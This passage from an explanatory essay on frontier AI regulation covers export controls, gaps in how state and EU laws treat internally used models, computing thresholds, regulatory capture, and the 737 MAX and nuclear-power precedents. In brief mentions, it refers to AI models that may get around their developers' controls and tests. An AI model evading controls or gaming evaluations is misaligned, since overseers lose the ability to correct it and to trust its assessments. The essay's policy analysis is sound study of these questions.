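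No court has ruled on these claims, but the case already supports people who prefer general law. A statute written for frontier AI didn't require a report of the attack, while nuisance law let the state sue without showing that anyone had been injured. But the state sued four months after the attack and drew on facts that OpenAI had published, so nuisance law would have been no help if the company hadn't published them.

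### Washington acts without a standing rule

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because of the model's hacking ability. Just Security pointed out that no government could have stopped the company from doing so. Within months, though, federal officials had used export controls to hold back Anthropic models and had got OpenAI to delay releasing one of its own.

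Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. They are a clumsy way to decide whether a model is safe enough for Americans to use, but officials already had them. The episode weakens the claim that governments always need years to respond, because officials can apply an existing power to a new problem much faster than the years it takes to create a new one.

Officials who act this way don't have to say in advance what would make them stop a model, or explain afterwards why they stopped one. Developers therefore can't prepare for the test, their rivals can't tell whether they will be treated the same way, and the public can't tell whether the danger was real. Officials can also drop the policy without repealing anything. Something similar happened earlier, when President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had made developers report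 their largest training runs.

A standing rule would solve most of this by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. It would also be slower to invoke, which could matter if an official believed a model was about to help someone attack the power grid. Many safety laws address the delay by allowing an emergency order that expires after a few weeks unless a court or the agency confirms it.

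### Models that never reach the market

Kwon and Casper compared how the AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill would treat a model that a company uses only internally, and found three gaps.

The two state laws mention internal use. A developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its controls, and the company must review its assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could avoid the review by calling months of daily use an experiment.

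Companies change their internal models continuously and mostly decide for themselves which changes are big enough to report. Suppose each day's adjustments make a model 1 percent faster at research. No single day's change looks important, but after 90 days the model is nearly two and a half times as fast, and the quarterly summary would arrive only after that had happened.

Regulators can't ask for documents about a model they don't know exists. Under New York's registration requirement, officials will learn which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running. In Europe, a company has to submit its detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market, so for a model used only inside the company, the regulator mostly gets a general description of the company's safety process.

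Legislators could close the first gap with a definition that covers, for example, any model that more than 100 employees use or that can start training runs. The third gap is harder to close because doing so requires someone inside the company. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site.

### How a computing threshold ages

Companies can use a computing threshold to determine in advance whether a law covers them, but the numbers go out of date. The European Commission changed one before it took effect. Its 2025 working paper suggested a threshold of 10²² operations for general-purpose models, and the final guidelines a few months later used 10²³, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

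A computing threshold can become outdated in two ways. If chips get cheaper and companies train bigger models, then models that are no longer near the frontier will cross 10²⁵ operations, and their developers will do paperwork about dangers that newer models have made irrelevant. Better methods also weaken a threshold, just as they would weaken Aguirre's cap. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model again falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in August 2025 would need less than 10²³ by late 2029. A system that Europe once presumed to pose a systemic risk would then use too little computing to count as a general-purpose model.

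Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new statute. In California, a state department will review SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can amend them. The European approach adapts faster and gives officials more discretion over which companies to burden.

### Precise rules and broad standards

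A precise rule might forbid a company to release a model that scores above 60 percent on a named test of biological knowledge, while a broad standard might require the company to take reasonable care. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzed the economics of this choice in 1992. A standard is easier to write than a rule but harder to apply, because somebody has to work out what it means in every case. A rule therefore makes more sense when the same situation comes up often.

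Suppose an agency spends $10 million on a rule that makes each model $500,000 cheaper to judge than under a standard. The rule pays for itself after 20 models, which takes ten months if six developers each release four models a year. If new methods make the rule obsolete in six months, it costs more than it saves, even if it was a good rule when the agency wrote it.

A precise rule is easier to enforce against a company with excellent lawyers because they have less to argue about, but the company also knows exactly how far it can go. A general standard like reasonable care covers dangers that nobody foresaw, such as the message boards in OpenAI's test. But a company may not learn what the standard requires until it loses a lawsuit, and nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a model that can get around its tests.

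The AI Act combines the two. The statute sets broad duties, and the code of practice translates them into measures that are easier to update. Ritchie and colleagues want something similar for Britain, with a regulator that works from principles. SB 53 takes a stranger approach by requiring developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. A developer that writes a vague framework therefore has a vague legal duty.

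Broad principles with revisable guidance are probably the best fit for a technology that changes this fast. They work only if the people revising the guidance understand frontier models, and the developers employ most of the people who do.

### How regulatory capture works

An industry can capture its regulator without bribing anyone, partly because a rule usually matters far more to the companies than to any member of the public. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to one developer and costs each of 300 million people $5. The public loses $1.5 billion, but no individual will spend a day in Washington to save $5, while the developer could spend $100 million on lobbyists and still gain $900 million.

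Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge and for future jobs. *Trust but Verify* is an example of the small world Karpf described. Its list of contributors shows that one has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles reports under SB 53, and one adviser, Dean Ball, to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them slanted their advice.

A rule shaped by the companies it regulates may be too weak, or strict in a way that hurts their competitors. A $20 million annual audit would cost 0.1 percent of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, but 10 percent for one with $200 million. SB 53 limits this effect by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

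In December, Axios reported that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge fits parts of the plan, because Anthropic could afford compulsory testing more easily than a newcomer could, and a rule that slowed the whole industry might preserve its lead. It doesn't fit the proposed wait before a new model can work on its successor, which would hurt whichever company has made the biggest leap most. Amodei also wants states to be free to go beyond federal law, so Anthropic would have to win over many legislatures instead of one. The charge is a good reason to have someone else draft the pacing rule, but not to reject the whole plan.

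Distrust of Amodei's motives isn't limited to one party. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a short item in the conservative *National Review*, writes that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, in the liberal *New Republic*, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but calls Trump "a fool" for saying that no regulation is needed.

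Supporters of regulation reply that the industry also lobbies to prevent rules, and often wins. California's legislators weakened SB 53 and dropped provisions on safety and liability after tech companies lobbied them, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. If capture means that policy serves the companies, a legislature that passes nothing can be captured too. We therefore can't decide whether to regulate based on Sacks's objection. But it is a reason to check whether a particular rule burdens the companies that support it, and whether people without a stake in the industry wrote it.

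### When officials punish a company

Besides the danger that a regulator will serve AI companies, there is a danger that a government will use its power over them for its own ends. The clearest case is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company insisted on limits to the military's use of Claude. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage American systems, and a federal judge later ruled the Pentagon's use of it against Anthropic unlawful.

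Many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how the military uses its tools. The Pentagon was also entitled to buy from someone else if it disliked the seller's terms, but it could have done so without declaring the seller a threat to national security.

The same administration was holding back Anthropic's models under export controls that summer. It may have had sound safety reasons, and no evidence has emerged that it acted in revenge, but it published too little about its reasons for outsiders to rule revenge out. Even without a threat, a company in this position might drop its objections to a military contract to get its next model approved.

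This is a strong argument against giving an agency open-ended power to block models, but a weaker one against AI legislation, because the administration did all this without an AI statute. A law would leave officials less room for abuse than they have now if it listed the permitted grounds for blocking a model, kept procurement disputes out of the decision, and replaced the improvised powers. If Congress only added a new power to the old ones, officials would have one more way to punish a company.

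### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. On the 737 MAX, Boeing installed software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know that. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

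In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A House committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

AI laws that rely on companies' own assessments can leave regulators with outdated information. A developer can change an internal model between quarterly summaries, just as Boeing changed its MCAS flight-control software after the FAA had formed a view of it.

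The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became extremely safe, so the 737 MAX precedent isn't an argument against all delegation. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over which of the manufacturers' employees could act for it. The FAA could draw on a century of aeronautical engineering, and it could ground every 737 MAX after the crashes. An AI regulator, however, has no comparable science and can't recall a model whose weights are public. Delegation is therefore riskier for AI, but also harder to avoid, because the government has so few AI experts.

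### Nuclear power

People who fear overregulation often cite nuclear power. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, but later cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. Critics blame regulators who kept adding requirements, sometimes to plants already half built. Officials have a strong incentive to add safeguards when they will be blamed for an accident but not for a delay.

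The critics are partly right, since rebuilding a half-finished plant is very expensive and safety rules did raise costs. But growth in electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose. Both changes would have hurt any project that takes a decade to build. A 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, led by Philip Eash-Gates, found that the cost of reactors' containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation explained only part of the rise.

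The newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got their licence in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Most of the delay and extra cost arose after the government had approved the reactors, and their designer went bankrupt during construction.

Frontier AI is less vulnerable to delays than nuclear construction because training a model takes months instead of a decade. A three-month review would be a nuisance to Anthropic but could seriously damage a company that had borrowed billions to build a single reactor. The delays from many small reviews could still add up, particularly for a company with only one product.

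The clearest lesson from nuclear power is to avoid changing the requirements halfway through a project. An AI regulator could apply a new test only to models whose training hasn't begun. It couldn't always do this, because a newly discovered danger may be in a model that is already training.
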